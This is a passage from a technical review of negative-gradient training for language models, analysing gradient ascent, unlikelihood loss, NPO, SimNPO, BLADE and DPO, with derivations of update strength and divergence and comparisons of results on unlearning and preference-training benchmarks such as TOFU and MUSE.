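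The hundredfold figure is correct as a comparison with ordinary training on the same token, which has almost nothing left to teach the model because the token already has a probability of 99%. But ordinary training also pushes with a strength of 0.99 on a token that the model had at 1%, and such tokens come up all the time.

The same bound applies to the true token. The penalty adds at most αp to its push, so a large coefficient can make the update large, but the update stays finite however confident the model is. Tuan and Wang report no exploding gradients in their dialogue experiment and attribute this to the low probabilities there, but the bound holds at every probability. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn of "gradient explosions" in the main text of *Negative Self-Distillation*, but in the appendix they derive a push on the penalised logit equal to p times a factor between zero and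 one.

Backpropagation turns the push on each logit into parameter changes by multiplying it by that logit's sensitivity to each parameter. These sensitivities can be large, but they don't depend on which loss produces the push. One penalised token can't send a larger gradient into the network than one very surprising token in ordinary training.

The bound also holds when the log(1−p) loss penalises many tokens at one position. The penalty on words already in the text can have hundreds of targets, but the pushes on them add up to their total probability, which is at most one. Gradient ascent on 500 candidates would apply the sharpening move 500 times, nearly always for words the model was very unlikely to write.

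Arithmetic can still cause a real failure. A program that computes p and then subtracts it from one gets zero when p rounds to one. In 32-bit numbers this happens when all the other tokens together hold less than about three parts in a hundred million. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in model training, it happens once p passes about 99.8%. The loss is then infinite, and the chain rule multiplies an infinite 1/(1−p) by a p(1−p) of zero. The result is not a number at all, and a single such value can spread to every parameter in one update. The cure is to avoid the subtraction:

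log(1 − p_c) = log Σ_{j≠c} exp(z_j) − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Computed this way, with the usual safeguards against overflow in the sums, the loss and its gradient stay finite for any ordinary set of logits.

### The trouble with confident words

Even when computed without numerical error, the unlikelihood loss pushes down with nearly full strength on every token in the unwanted text that the model predicts confidently. Most of these tokens aren't what makes the text unwanted, as Pei and colleagues point out. A token with a probability above 90% is usually a comma, a preposition or the rest of a fixed phrase, and lowering that probability damages the model's grammar.

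A response's perplexity sets a minimum for the total push. The average probability of its tokens is at least one divided by its perplexity, because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers. The log(1−p) loss therefore pushes down a wrong answer with a perplexity of 1.25 by an average of at least 0.8 per token, while ordinary training on the same answer would push by an average of at most 0.2.

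Words common to a good and a bad response show the conflict most directly. Suppose training rewards and penalises the same token in nearly the same context, with coefficient β on the penalty. Following Tuan and Wang's analysis of this case, the net push on its logit is:

- gradient ascent: (1−β)(1−p)
- unlikelihood: 1 − (1+β)p
- penalty on p: (1−p)(1−βp)

When the penalty and the reward have equal weight (β = 1), gradient ascent cancels the reward. Unlikelihood pushes the token's probability towards 1/(1+β), or 50%, even if the token is a comma that should be at 99%. A penalty on p leaves a small net upward push at every probability. Tuan and Wang attribute broken language after unlikelihood training to a high rate of negative gradients. The pull towards 1/(1+β) explains the damage without any explosion.

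Tuan and Wang's 2024 experiments fit this account, though the models were small even for 2024. They trained T5 models of 60 to 738 million parameters on CausalDialogue, a set of conversations in which the same reply is right after one context and wrong after a slightly different one, so every reply token appears in both good and bad examples. They tuned β separately for each method. Unlikelihood training separated the good and bad contexts better than ordinary training but had worse perplexity. ExMATE improved on both measures, while DPO hardly learned anything.

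The second dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, pairs a preferred reply with a rejected reply to the same conversation. On Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, DPO separated the two replies most but increased perplexity, while ExMATE had the lowest perplexity. Using GPT-4 as judge, Tuan and Wang found that ExMATE followed by DPO beat ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO in 56% of comparisons and lost in 38%.

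The measure of separation is weak evidence because it subtracts one whole-response probability from another, and on CausalDialogue these differences were below 10^−26. The GPT-4 evaluation did not include unlikelihood training. The perplexity results are more useful, and they favour the loss that leaves confident tokens alone.

### A very small coefficient

Mu and colleagues want a model that explores many lines of reasoning because they then train it by reinforcement learning. They use the ordinary loss on 50,000 correct solutions that the model finds unlikely, and the unlikelihood loss on 50,000 wrong solutions that it finds likely. Unlikelihood suits the wrong solutions because a step against a leading token spreads probability out. In the train example, the step against *late* raises the entropy by about 0.35η, compared with 0.15η under gradient ascent.

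They multiply the penalty by 0.0001 to prevent the supposed explosion. Their reason is mistaken, but a small coefficient is still justified because the pushes add up over a long solution. Their models with 1.5 billion parameters wrote about 15,000 tokens per problem on one competition test. If a wrong solution of that length is mostly confident text, the penalty pushes down hard on well over ten thousand tokens, many of them punctuation and correct algebra. The coefficient reduces the sum of those pushes to at most 1.5.

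At that strength the penalty has little measured effect on accuracy. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 20.2% of problems after conventional fine-tuning, 26.2% after training on the unlikely correct solutions alone, and 25.6% when Mu and colleagues added the penalty. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 35.7%, 38.8% and 37.0%. After reinforcement learning, the models trained with the penalty were no longer behind. The smaller model solved 29.0% with the penalty and 28.4% without it, and the larger model solved 41.3% either way. Nearly all the improvement came from the choice of correct solutions, though the penalty did give the model more entropy at the start of reinforcement learning, as intended.

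Their test covers too narrow a range of coefficients to show instability. On the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American school competition, the smaller model scored 35.4% and 26.7% with a coefficient of 0.0001, 26.7% and 15.0% with 0.0003, and 30.2% and 24.8% with 0.0005. An explosion would get worse as the coefficient rises, but the middle value scored lowest. All three are far below the value of 1 that Mu and colleagues warn about.

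### A gate and a gentler loss

Pei and colleagues keep the penalty strong but try to direct it at specific tokens. Their method, negative self-distillation, has the model solve a problem and then write itself a bad instruction, such as a description of a student who skips a vital check. Two frozen copies of the original model score each token of the solution, one given only the problem and the other given the bad instruction as well. Training penalises each token in proportion to a gate G, which is the increase in the token's probability that the instruction causes, or zero if there is no increase.

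The gate helps less than its description suggests, because it still puts more weight on tokens of style than on tokens that carry the reasoning. On 100 training problems, Pei and colleagues found that the average style token got 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight as the average reasoning token, depending on the kind of bad instruction. The ratio was 5.4 for the method they were improving on.

They also change the loss, passing −log(1−p) through a sigmoid, which squashes any number into the range from zero to one. The result simplifies to 1/(2−p), and the push on the penalised logit becomes

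G · p(1−p)/(2−p)²

The loss is now bounded above and below, and the push goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Leaving G aside, the push peaks at 0.125 when p is two thirds. When p is 99.9%, it is 0.001, compared with 0.999 for plain unlikelihood. This is close to a penalty on p with a smaller coefficient. It barely pushes down commas the model is certain of, but it also barely pushes down reasoning errors the model is certain of.

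The last part is an anchor to the original model, which Pei and colleagues describe as a KL divergence estimated from the sampled token alone, with a coefficient of 0.01. Its gradient is that of ordinary training on the sampled token, weighted by 0.01 times the original model's probability for that token. The anchor therefore always pushes the token's probability up, against the penalty. While the model is still close to the original, the two balance when G equals 0.01·(2−p)². The anchor is stronger on tokens whose probability the bad instruction raised by less than one to four percentage points, depending on p, and the penalty is stronger on the rest.

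Training Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, without using the answers, raised their average scores across seven benchmarks. The gain was 2.3 points for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 points with 4 billion and 6.0 points with 8 billion. The 95% confidence intervals all excluded zero. In the longer "thinking" mode, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 3.0 points.

Pei and colleagues justify the sigmoid by comparing the loss values and gradients of the two forms on sampled tokens. Their training comparison tests the anchor. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter run oscillated sharply, drifted far from the original model, and collapsed at around step 120, even though it used the gate and no single push could exceed 0.125.

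## What happens over many steps: divergence and what stops it

Capping each push, as Pei and colleagues' loss does, doesn't limit the total after many steps. The total depends on whether the pushes eventually balance. They do in ordinary training, but gradient ascent has no balance point where training can settle. Most remedies either weaken the push as the penalised token's probability falls or add an opposing push.

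### A balance point that repels

Suppose the unwanted text continues a given context in several ways, and let q_i be the share of cases in which token i comes next. Averaged over those cases, the sharpening move and the drop on the penalised token change the logits by

Δz = η(p − q)

Ordinary training on the same text moves the logits by η(q − p), while gradient ascent moves them by η(p − q). Here η is the learning rate, p is the model's token probabilities and q is the text's token frequencies. Both updates are zero when p matches q. If the model gives a token slightly too much probability, ordinary training lowers its logit and narrows the gap, while gradient ascent raises the logit and widens the gap.

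Suppose the unwanted text continues "The train was" with *late* in 70% of cases and *full* in the other 30%, and these are the only two tokens. If a model starts with *late* at 71%, pushing down the unwanted text leads it to write only *late*, the more common word in that text. If it starts at 69%, it ends up writing only *full*. While the gap from 70% is small, it doubles about every 1.65 units of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

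Unlearning usually targets a single memorised continuation, so q is 1 for one token and 0 for the rest. The balance point is then p = 1, and a model that has memorised the text starts very close to it.

### Two tokens from an even start

The speed of the drift is easiest to see with two tokens, where the penalised one starts at p = 0.5. Let u be its logit minus the other token's logit, and let the steps be so small that training runs continuously, at a rate of one. Gradient ascent lowers the penalised logit at the rate 1 − p and raises the other at the same rate, so

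du/dt = −2(1 − p), which gives u + e^u = 1 − 2t

The unlikelihood loss multiplies this push by its weight, p/(1−p), so

du/dt = −2p, which gives u − e^(−u) = −1 − 2t

| Time t | p under gradient ascent | p under unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.00012 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.052 |
| 50 | 1 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0.010 |

Once p is small, log p under gradient ascent is about 1 − 2t, so each unit of time divides p by about 7.4. Under unlikelihood, p is about 1/(2t) and log p falls only as fast as −log(2t), so halving p again takes about as long as all the training so far. Neither loss stops pushing p down while p is positive, but under unlikelihood p eventually falls so slowly that it hardly matters.

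A memorised token makes gradient ascent hard to time. Starting from p = 0.99, gradient ascent takes 46 units to reach 0.90, because its push is weak on confident tokens. It needs 5 more units to reach 0.5, and another 5 take it to about 0.0001. Anyone watching the probability sees very little for most of the run and then has a short window in which to stop. (Optimisers such as Adam, which enlarge small gradients, would shorten the slow phase.)

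### What the growing logits do to the weights

Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stable Forgetting* that, for a plain feedforward network, if the loss on the unwanted text goes to infinity, so do the logits. If the activations entering the final layer stay bounded, that layer's weights must then grow without limit. If the activations don't stay bounded, the gradient on the weights becomes arbitrarily large at some steps. They also prove that the instability spreads back to earlier layers.

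These results describe infinitely long training runs, but Garg and colleagues also found excessive growth in practice, mostly in the feedforward layers and much less in the attention layers. The growth persisted under gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on text the model should retain.

Their remedy limits the weights directly. They freeze the original weights and train only an added matrix, the product of two narrow ones (a low-rank adapter, or LoRA), which they pass through a bounded function such as tanh or a sine. This limits how far the weights can go, but it doesn't weaken the push or add an opposing force, so a long run can still push them to that limit.

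### Collapse in unlearning

The clearest measurements of gradient-ascent collapse come from TOFU, a benchmark of question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, with 20 pairs per author. A developer trains a model on all the pairs, then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the developer can also train a comparison model on all the pairs except those about the authors to be forgotten.

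TOFU has two main scores:

- **Model utility** combines nine measurements on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. It is zero if any of the nine is zero.
- **Forget quality** is the p-value of a statistical test. For each forgotten question, the test takes how likely the model finds wrong answers relative to a correct one, and compares these ratios with the retrained model's. Zhang and colleagues count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. It means only that the test could not tell the two models apart.

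On the 1% task, Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply, with or without a term for retained text. On the larger tasks, its forget quality peaked below 0.05 and then dropped to exponentially small values. The best step to stop at varied with no clear pattern across cases. The model's KL divergence from the original grew explosively on the questions it was meant to forget.

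*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports exact figures for forgetting 5% of the authors with Llama-2-7B-chat, averaged over five trials. The two methods described below, negative preference optimization (NPO) and its variant SimNPO, both include a term for retained text in these trials.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 |
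| Retrained without the authors | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent plus retained text | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Gradient ascent removes the answers but still scores almost zero on forget quality, because a broken model is easy to distinguish from one that was never trained on the authors. Adding retained text restores most of the utility but does not improve forget quality.

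### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues derive NPO from DPO by deleting the preferred response from its loss and keeping only the rejected one. Let r be the probability of the whole unwanted response under the current model, divided by its probability under a frozen copy from before unlearning, the reference model. The loss for that response is

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by the weight

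2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and the weight are both 1, so the first step of NPO is plain gradient ascent. As the response becomes unlikely relative to the reference model, the weight falls towards zero. If β shrinks to zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

NPO therefore changes the strength of the push but adds no opposing force. How quickly the push fades depends heavily on β and on the length of the response, because r is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. In a 50-token answer where every token has lost a tenth of its probability, r is about 0.005. The weight is then about 0.01 if β is 1, but 0.74 if β is 0.1. In the two-token case, NPO with β = 1 takes p from 0.5 to 0.0027 by t = 50. With β = 0.1 it takes p to about 10⁻¹³, which is far above 10⁻⁴³ but still a steep decline.

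The theorem on divergence speed covers a classifier with two classes that learns by plain gradient descent. It measures how far the classifier's scores on the n unwanted examples have moved after t steps. Up to constants, this distance is

- ηt/√n under gradient ascent
- √n · log(1 + ηt/n) under NPO

NPO therefore also diverges, but exponentially more slowly. The proof assumes that the feature vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so that an update on one example hardly affects the others. It also leaves out retained text, so it bounds the speed of the drift but does not show how much drift a language model can undergo before it collapses.

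The theorem also differs from practice because Zhang and colleagues ran TOFU with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. If the whole gradient shrinks slowly, AdamW can undo much of the shrinking. The fading weight still matters when the loss contains a second term, because it then changes the balance between the two terms.

In the experiments, NPO did much better than gradient ascent. On the 5% task, only the NPO variants exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. On the 10% task, only NPO with retained text did so while keeping most of the model's utility. The KL divergence on the forgotten questions levelled off at a moderate value, and the model answered those questions in fluent sentences with wrong facts. Zhang and colleagues then tested forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors. NPO exceeded a forget quality of 0.05 with utility above 0.55, provided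 they weighted the retained text 5 and 12 times as heavily as the NPO term, respectively.

### What later work found about NPO

Fan and colleagues repeated Zhang and colleagues' comparison and still saw damage. The model trained with NPO kept a utility of 0.57, but the probability it gave to correct answers about the authors it was supposed to remember fell from 0.99 to 0.51. Some of its answers to questions it was supposed to forget contained repeated text. On the Books task of MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, NPO lowered the score for retained knowledge from 67.0 to 23.7, while a retrained model scored 74.5.

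They blame two features of the weight. First, it is close to 1 for most examples during the first epoch, so NPO acts like gradient ascent when the model has the most capability left to lose. Second, it compares each response with the reference, which they argue directs unlearning effort to the wrong examples. Forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the forgotten answers and 0.81 on the longer half. They add that NPO gives strongly memorised text a smaller weight because its reference probability is high. That holds only if strongly and weakly memorised text have the same current probability. Unlearning starts from the reference model, so r is 1 for every example at the beginning, however well the model memorised it.

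Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model. It replaces r with g, the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and divides the weight by the number of tokens. The push then fades only when the typical token is unlikely in absolute terms, which takes much longer than a fall in r. When g is 0.1 and β is 1, the weight is still 0.18 divided by the number of tokens.

Results for SimNPO conflict. Fan and colleagues found slightly higher utility than with NPO. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) notes that no term in the loss limits the distance from the original model, and reports a stark loss of utility even when training includes retained text. In *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026), the model trained with SimNPO kept almost all its utility on the 5% task but barely forgot anything, still giving the unwanted answers an average probability of 0.85. Such large differences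 suggest that the learning rate, the length of training and the weight on retained text matter at least as much as the formula.

The fading push can leave correct answers only partly suppressed, according to *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper measures the gap in log-probability between the correct token and its strongest rival, at the most uncertain position in each forgotten answer. Across 14 unlearning methods and three sizes of Llama 3, this gap ended above that of a retrained model in 41 of 42 cases. The exception was a run of gradient ascent with retained text, in which the model had lost its general utility. Training the smallest models on 20 of the forgotten examples brought back much of the rest.

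Their explanation is that once the push has faded, the retained text determines where the model stops. The two-token case supports this. If the penalty is the unlikelihood loss and an opposing force of strength λ pulls p back towards q, the two balance at p = λq/(1 + λ). With q at 0.5 and λ at 0.1, p settles at about 0.045, however long training runs. But the explanation can't be complete, since four of the 14 methods have a push that doesn't fade, and these mostly stopped in the same band. For these four methods, Yin and colleagues assume the lower limit that their theorem needs.

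Their remedy adds a penalty whose strength depends on how far the gap is above the retrained model's, so it keeps pushing after the token has become unlikely and fades once the gap is well below that level. With this penalty, the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones after the same 20-example attack fell from 0.41 to 0.18, averaged over the 14 methods. Utility also fell, from 0.27 to 0.11. A loss that keeps pushing produces deeper forgetting than one that stops early, but it damages more of the model.

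### A push that switches off

The weights in NPO and unlikelihood approach zero without reaching it. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues use a loss that does reach it. For each position in the unwanted text they compute the entropy H of the model's next-token distribution, and the loss is

max(0, τ·log V − H)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Below the target entropy, training flattens the distribution. At or above it, the gradient is exactly zero. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a τ of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the target is 5.2 nats, which is as uncertain as an even choice among about 180 tokens.

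This changes both the strength and the direction of the push. The gradient of H lowers the logit of every token whose probability is above e^(−H) and raises the others, regardless of which token the unwanted text contains. It can't cause a squeeze, because it moves probability away from the leading tokens. Without a clamp, the push has a resting point at the even distribution over the whole vocabulary, although Toufikuzzaman and colleagues write that it continues indefinitely. Their clamp stops the flattening before it reaches that point.

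The target is still a very uncertain distribution, so at the forgotten positions the method aims for something close to random text. Two other parts of BLADE are meant to keep the randomness from spreading beyond those positions. Before each forgetting step, the model takes several steps of ordinary training on retained text. The forgetting step itself carries a penalty if the loss on retained text exceeds a limit, and the penalty's coefficient rises quickly after each violation and falls slowly afterwards. All of this training updates only low-rank adapters, which hold about 0.2% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model.

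On MUSE Books, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues swapped out one part at a time. The combined score rewards both forgetting and retention.

| Version | Unwanted text reproduced | Retained knowledge | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.000 | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| No clamp on the entropy | 0.003 | 0.604 | 0.780 |
| Gradient ascent as the forgetting loss | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| NPO as the forgetting loss | 0.997 | 0.662 | 0.009 |
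| No penalty for exceeding the budget | 0.002 | 0.092 | 0.233 |

These results come from a single random seed, but the differences are large. Gradient ascent overwhelmed the protection for retained text, while with NPO the protection prevented any forgetting. The last row shows that a zero gradient isn't enough by itself. Even with the clamp and the repair steps, the model lost most of what it was meant to keep, because the damage occurred before the unwanted positions reached their target.

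On TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, BLADE kept a utility of 0.597 after forgetting 5% of the authors, while gradient ascent fell to 0.008 and NPO to 0.454. BLADE's combined scores of 0.80 to 0.81 were well above the retrained models' 0.66 to 0.68, but this is a sign that it forgot too much. The BLADE model gave the unwanted answers an average probability of 0.015, while a model that had never seen them gave 0.127. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also had a language model judge the answers, but it scored fluency only on retained questions, so the scores don't show how the BLADE model writes when asked about a forgotten author.

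BLADE came second on MUSE News to PDU, which also limits the loss on retained text but uses a different forgetting loss. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues made the forget set four times as large, PDU's score fell to 0.005. After two consecutive unlearning requests, it fell from 0.58 to 0.02. BLADE's score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 in both tests, including through four consecutive requests. BLADE's protection against an attacker who retrains the model on the forgotten text was weaker, and the researchers list this as a limitation.

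### Likelihood on good data

Ordinary training on good text, which He and Glass found necessary in 2019, is an opposing force. It leaves the push on the unwanted token as it was and adds one in the other direction. Whether the two balance depends on their relative strength. Suppose that in the same context the good text has token distribution g and a weight of λ, and the unwanted text has distribution q. The logits move by

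Δz = η[λ(g − p) − (q − p)] = η[λg − q − (λ − 1)p]

When λ is 1, the model's own probabilities cancel out. The squeeze disappears, as in Ren's pairs of updates, but the logits keep moving at the constant rate g − q. Gradient difference with equal weights therefore has no equilibrium, even in the best case, where good and bad text share a context.

When λ is above 1, the last term pulls the model back, but nothing holds up a token that never appears in the good text. Suppose good text continues "The train was" with *late* in 70% of cases and *full* in 30%, and gradient ascent penalises *purple*, the only other token. The logit of *purple* falls without limit for every λ, but a strong enough likelihood term stops the sharpening that comes with the fall. At λ = 5, *late* and *full* settle at 75% and 25%, close to the good text. At λ = 2 they settle at 90% and 10%, and at λ = 1.5 *full* disappears.

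Forgetting and retention are easier to balance with NPO because its push to lower the forget text's probability fades. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on retained text from 0 to 5 on the 10% task. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose until the weight reached about 2, then dropped. They suggest that the retained text preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, which makes the model more like a retrained one.

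Training on good data can also replace the negative update. One baseline in the TOFU experiments trains the model to answer forgotten questions with "I don't know". This is ordinary training, so its loss has a minimum, and it was more stable than gradient ascent. But its forget quality on the 5% task was about 2 × 10⁻⁹, no better than gradient ascent, because a model that had never seen the forgotten data would have guessed instead of saying "I don't know". The trained model also tended to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

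### A penalty for leaving the reference model

A KL penalty is another opposing force, which pulls the model's distribution towards that of the frozen reference model. It needs no good text for the prompt, because the reference model supplies a full distribution. The pull depends on the order of the two models in the KL divergence. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, a 2026 paper on models that fill in masked words, derives the gradients for both orders. With the reference first, KL(reference‖model), the pull on each logit equals the gap between the reference probability and the model's. With the model first, KL(model‖reference), the model's own probability multiplies the pull.

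The second form is therefore weak where it is most needed. If the reference gives a token 50% and training has driven it to one in a million, the pull on its logit is 0.5 with the reference first and about 0.00001 with the model first. The formula Zhang and colleagues give for their KL penalty puts the model first. On the 5% task, gradient ascent with this penalty applied to retained text still failed to reach a forget quality of 0.05.

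A KL penalty with the reference model as its first argument can stop the penalised token's probability from falling to zero, which a likelihood term on good text can't do if the token never appears in that text. Gradient ascent pushes a nearly vanished token down with strength 1, and a penalty with weight λ pulls it up with strength at most λ times its reference probability, so the fall stops only if that product exceeds 1. For a token with a reference probability of 50%, λ must be above 2, and with λ = 4 the token settles at one third. If the push fades as the token's probability falls, any positive λ is enough to stop the fall.

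Developers rarely apply the penalty to the unwanted text, because that would preserve what they want to remove. Yin and colleagues apply it to general instructions unrelated to the forgotten authors. In their ablation, utility was 0.149 with the penalty and 0.091 without it, both far below the 0.27 that the models had before. The penalty therefore limited the damage but did not prevent it. The attack recovered similar amounts either way.

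An anchor of this kind acts directly only on the contexts in its own data. The model's distribution on other contexts can still shift, because the forgetting updates change parameters that every context uses.

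## How the push spreads through a whole model: preference training

Penalizing one response also changes the model's predictions for other text, most of all text that the model represents in a similar way. In preference training, the preferred and rejected answers are often similar, so penalizing the rejected answer can also lower the probability of the preferred one.

### Three factors in one update

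Ren and Sutherland work out how a training step on one text, u, changes the model's next-token prediction after another text, o. For a small step, the change in the log-probabilities at o is a product of three factors:

Δ log p(o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

The factors apply from right to left. G, the residual, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at u, and a negative gradient reverses its sign. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, turns a push on the logits at u into a change in the logits at o. It is large when both sets of logits depend on the same parameters in the same way. A turns these logit changes into log-probability changes by subtracting their average, weighted by the probabilities at o, so it depends only on the current prediction there.

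The single-position analysis is the case where u and o are the same text. In this case, if only the output layer learns, K multiplies every logit change by the squared length of the feature vector. For two different texts, K multiplies by the inner product of their feature vectors, which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. The logit changes at o are therefore proportional to those at u, whatever the model was predicting at o.

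Take the step against *purple* after "The train was", where *late* has 70%, *full* 20%, *early* 8% and *purple* 2%. Suppose the features have length 1 and the inner product with the features of "The bottle was" is 0.5. The second context then receives half of each logit change, in units of η:

| Token | Probability after "The bottle was" | Logit change | Probability change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *full* | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.041 |
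| *purple* | 0.08 | −0.49 | −0.044 |
| *late* | 0.01 | +0.35 | +0.003 |
| *early* | 0.01 | +0.04 | −0.0001 |

*Purple* loses probability in a sentence that wasn't part of the training step, and the word whose logit rises most is *late*, which makes no sense there. If the training continues for about ten units of time (steps multiplied by learning rate), *late* catches up with *full*. An unlikely token can't catch up like this in the single-position analysis, but here the push comes from a context where *late* was already the most likely word. This is one possible explanation for the unlikely token that took over in Li and colleagues' Llama-2 run.

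For a response of many tokens, the contributions of all its positions add up. The context at each position is the prompt plus the response so far, so K depends on the responses as well as the prompts. The formula can therefore describe how penalising one answer changes the probability of another answer to the same question.

The analysis depends on K being fairly stable during training, at least in its ranking of which texts influence which. Ren and Sutherland checked this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The size of K changed a lot, but the ranking settled after the first few dozen epochs. For a language model, K takes too much computation to calculate directly, so they tracked a lower bound on its size, calculated from the observed changes in probability. The bound was fairly steady, but this is weaker evidence because K could change a good deal while staying above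 it. Ren calls the method "force analysis" in his thesis and notes that its tests on language models stop at about 3 billion parameters and medium-sized datasets.

### Similar texts rise and fall together

In the digit experiment, training on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the two look alike. Over many steps these effects accumulated, and the network came to confuse 4 with 9 and 5 with 3 more than other pairs.

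Language models behave in a similar way during ordinary fine-tuning on preferred answers. Ren and Sutherland found that the trained answer's probability rose throughout, while the probability of its paraphrases rose slightly and then fell. They attribute this to similarity, which pulls the paraphrases up while the training push is strong. Once the model has learned the answer, that push fades, and the paraphrases lose probability because all probabilities must sum to one. The probability of randomly shuffled words, which resemble no real answer, fell from the start. The probability of answers to other training questions kept rising, which may be one reason fine-tuned models sometimes answer a question with material that belongs to another question.

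A negative gradient reverses the sign of the residual, so the same similarity now lowers the probability of related text. Penalising an answer also penalises its paraphrases and, to a lesser degree, any fluent answer to the same question, usually including the preferred one.

### The DPO gradient

Direct preference optimization compares the current model π with a frozen reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

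L = −log σ(β·m), where m = log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]

Here σ is the sigmoid and β is a positive constant. The margin m is the number of nats by which the current model separates the two responses more than the reference does. With a = σ(βm), the residuals at each position are

- preferred response: β(1−a)·(p − e⁺)
- rejected response: −β(1−a)·(p − e⁻)

where p is the predicted distribution at that position and e⁺ or e⁻ has a 1 at the token in the response and 0 elsewhere. DPO is therefore ordinary training on one response and gradient ascent on the other, both scaled by the same factor, β(1−a).

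That factor shrinks as the two responses separate. If β is 0.1, the factor is 0.05 at the start, when the model equals the reference, and falls to 0.027 at a margin m of 10 nats, 0.005 at 30 and 0.0007 at 50. A larger β weakens the update when βm is above about 1.28 and strengthens it below that, although Ren and Sutherland say it weakens the update once the margin is positive.

DPO's factor depends on the margin, not on how unlikely the rejected response has become. If both responses become a million times less likely, the margin is still zero, so the loss is unchanged and the push is as strong as on the first step. In negative preference optimization, by contrast, the push fades as the unwanted response becomes unlikely.

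### What fell and what rose

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion) on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, ChatGPT's paraphrases of each, answers to other questions, an unrelated English sentence and shuffled words.

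During DPO, every tracked response lost probability, although in several runs the preferred answer gained some at first. The order of the losses fits the decomposition. The rejected answer fell faster than its paraphrases, and the preferred answer fell more slowly than its paraphrases. Paraphrases of rejected answers also fell faster than paraphrases of preferred ones, although training had used neither. The margin between preferred and rejected answers kept widening, so the training was working by the measure DPO optimizes.

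The greedy tokens, the model's top-ranked choices at each position of the preferred answer, gained probability instead. Their total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Supervised fine-tuning raised the preferred answer's log-probability less, from −130 to −90. If the answers averaged, say, 100 tokens, the typical top token's probability would have risen from about 32% to 53%.

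The measurement has to be made token by token. An answer with a log-probability of −130 has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁶, so all the tracked answers together lost too little probability to show up anywhere else. Predictions became more peaked at these positions, as squeezing would cause, but squeezing may not have been the only cause, since the top tokens also gained under supervised training, although more slowly. The greedy tokens also don't form an answer that the model would write, because each one follows the preferred answer's text rather than the earlier greedy tokens.

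Ren and Sutherland also varied the amount of supervised fine-tuning before DPO, using zero, one or ten epochs. With more fine-tuning, the tracked responses lost probability faster once DPO began. They reason that longer fine-tuning makes predictions more peaked and the rejected answers less likely, both of which make squeezing worse. The experiment changes both at once, so it doesn't show which matters more.

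### Training on the rejected responses first

If penalising unlikely text causes the damage, making that text more likely beforehand should reduce the damage. Ren and Sutherland therefore added the rejected answers to the supervised fine-tuning data, so the model learned to produce both preferred and rejected answers. They then ran DPO as usual.

As predicted, the log-probability of the greedy tokens dropped sharply when DPO started, because the penalty now fell on high-probability tokens. It ended well below its level in the standard pipeline, and the other responses lost probability more slowly.

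They then compared answers from the two pipelines on up to 1,000 test questions, using Qwen1.5-1.8B trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-3.5 Turbo (ChatGPT) and Claude 3 Haiku judged the answers. The table gives the share of comparisons the new pipeline won.

| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

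Before DPO the new pipeline is slightly worse, as expected for a model that has just learned to write inferior answers. After DPO it is ahead, although Claude's 51.5% is too close to 50% to distinguish from chance with 1,000 comparisons. The two judges agree on the order of the results but not on their size.

The benefit is hard to interpret because the new pipeline saw twice as many supervised examples, and no control received the same amount of extra text from another source. The extra examples didn't help before DPO, though, which suggests that more data alone doesn't explain the gain. Ren and Sutherland also left out of the comparison degenerate answers, the failure the new pipeline was meant to prevent. They say these answers were less common with the new pipeline, so the win rates may understate its advantage.

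### Likelihood displacement

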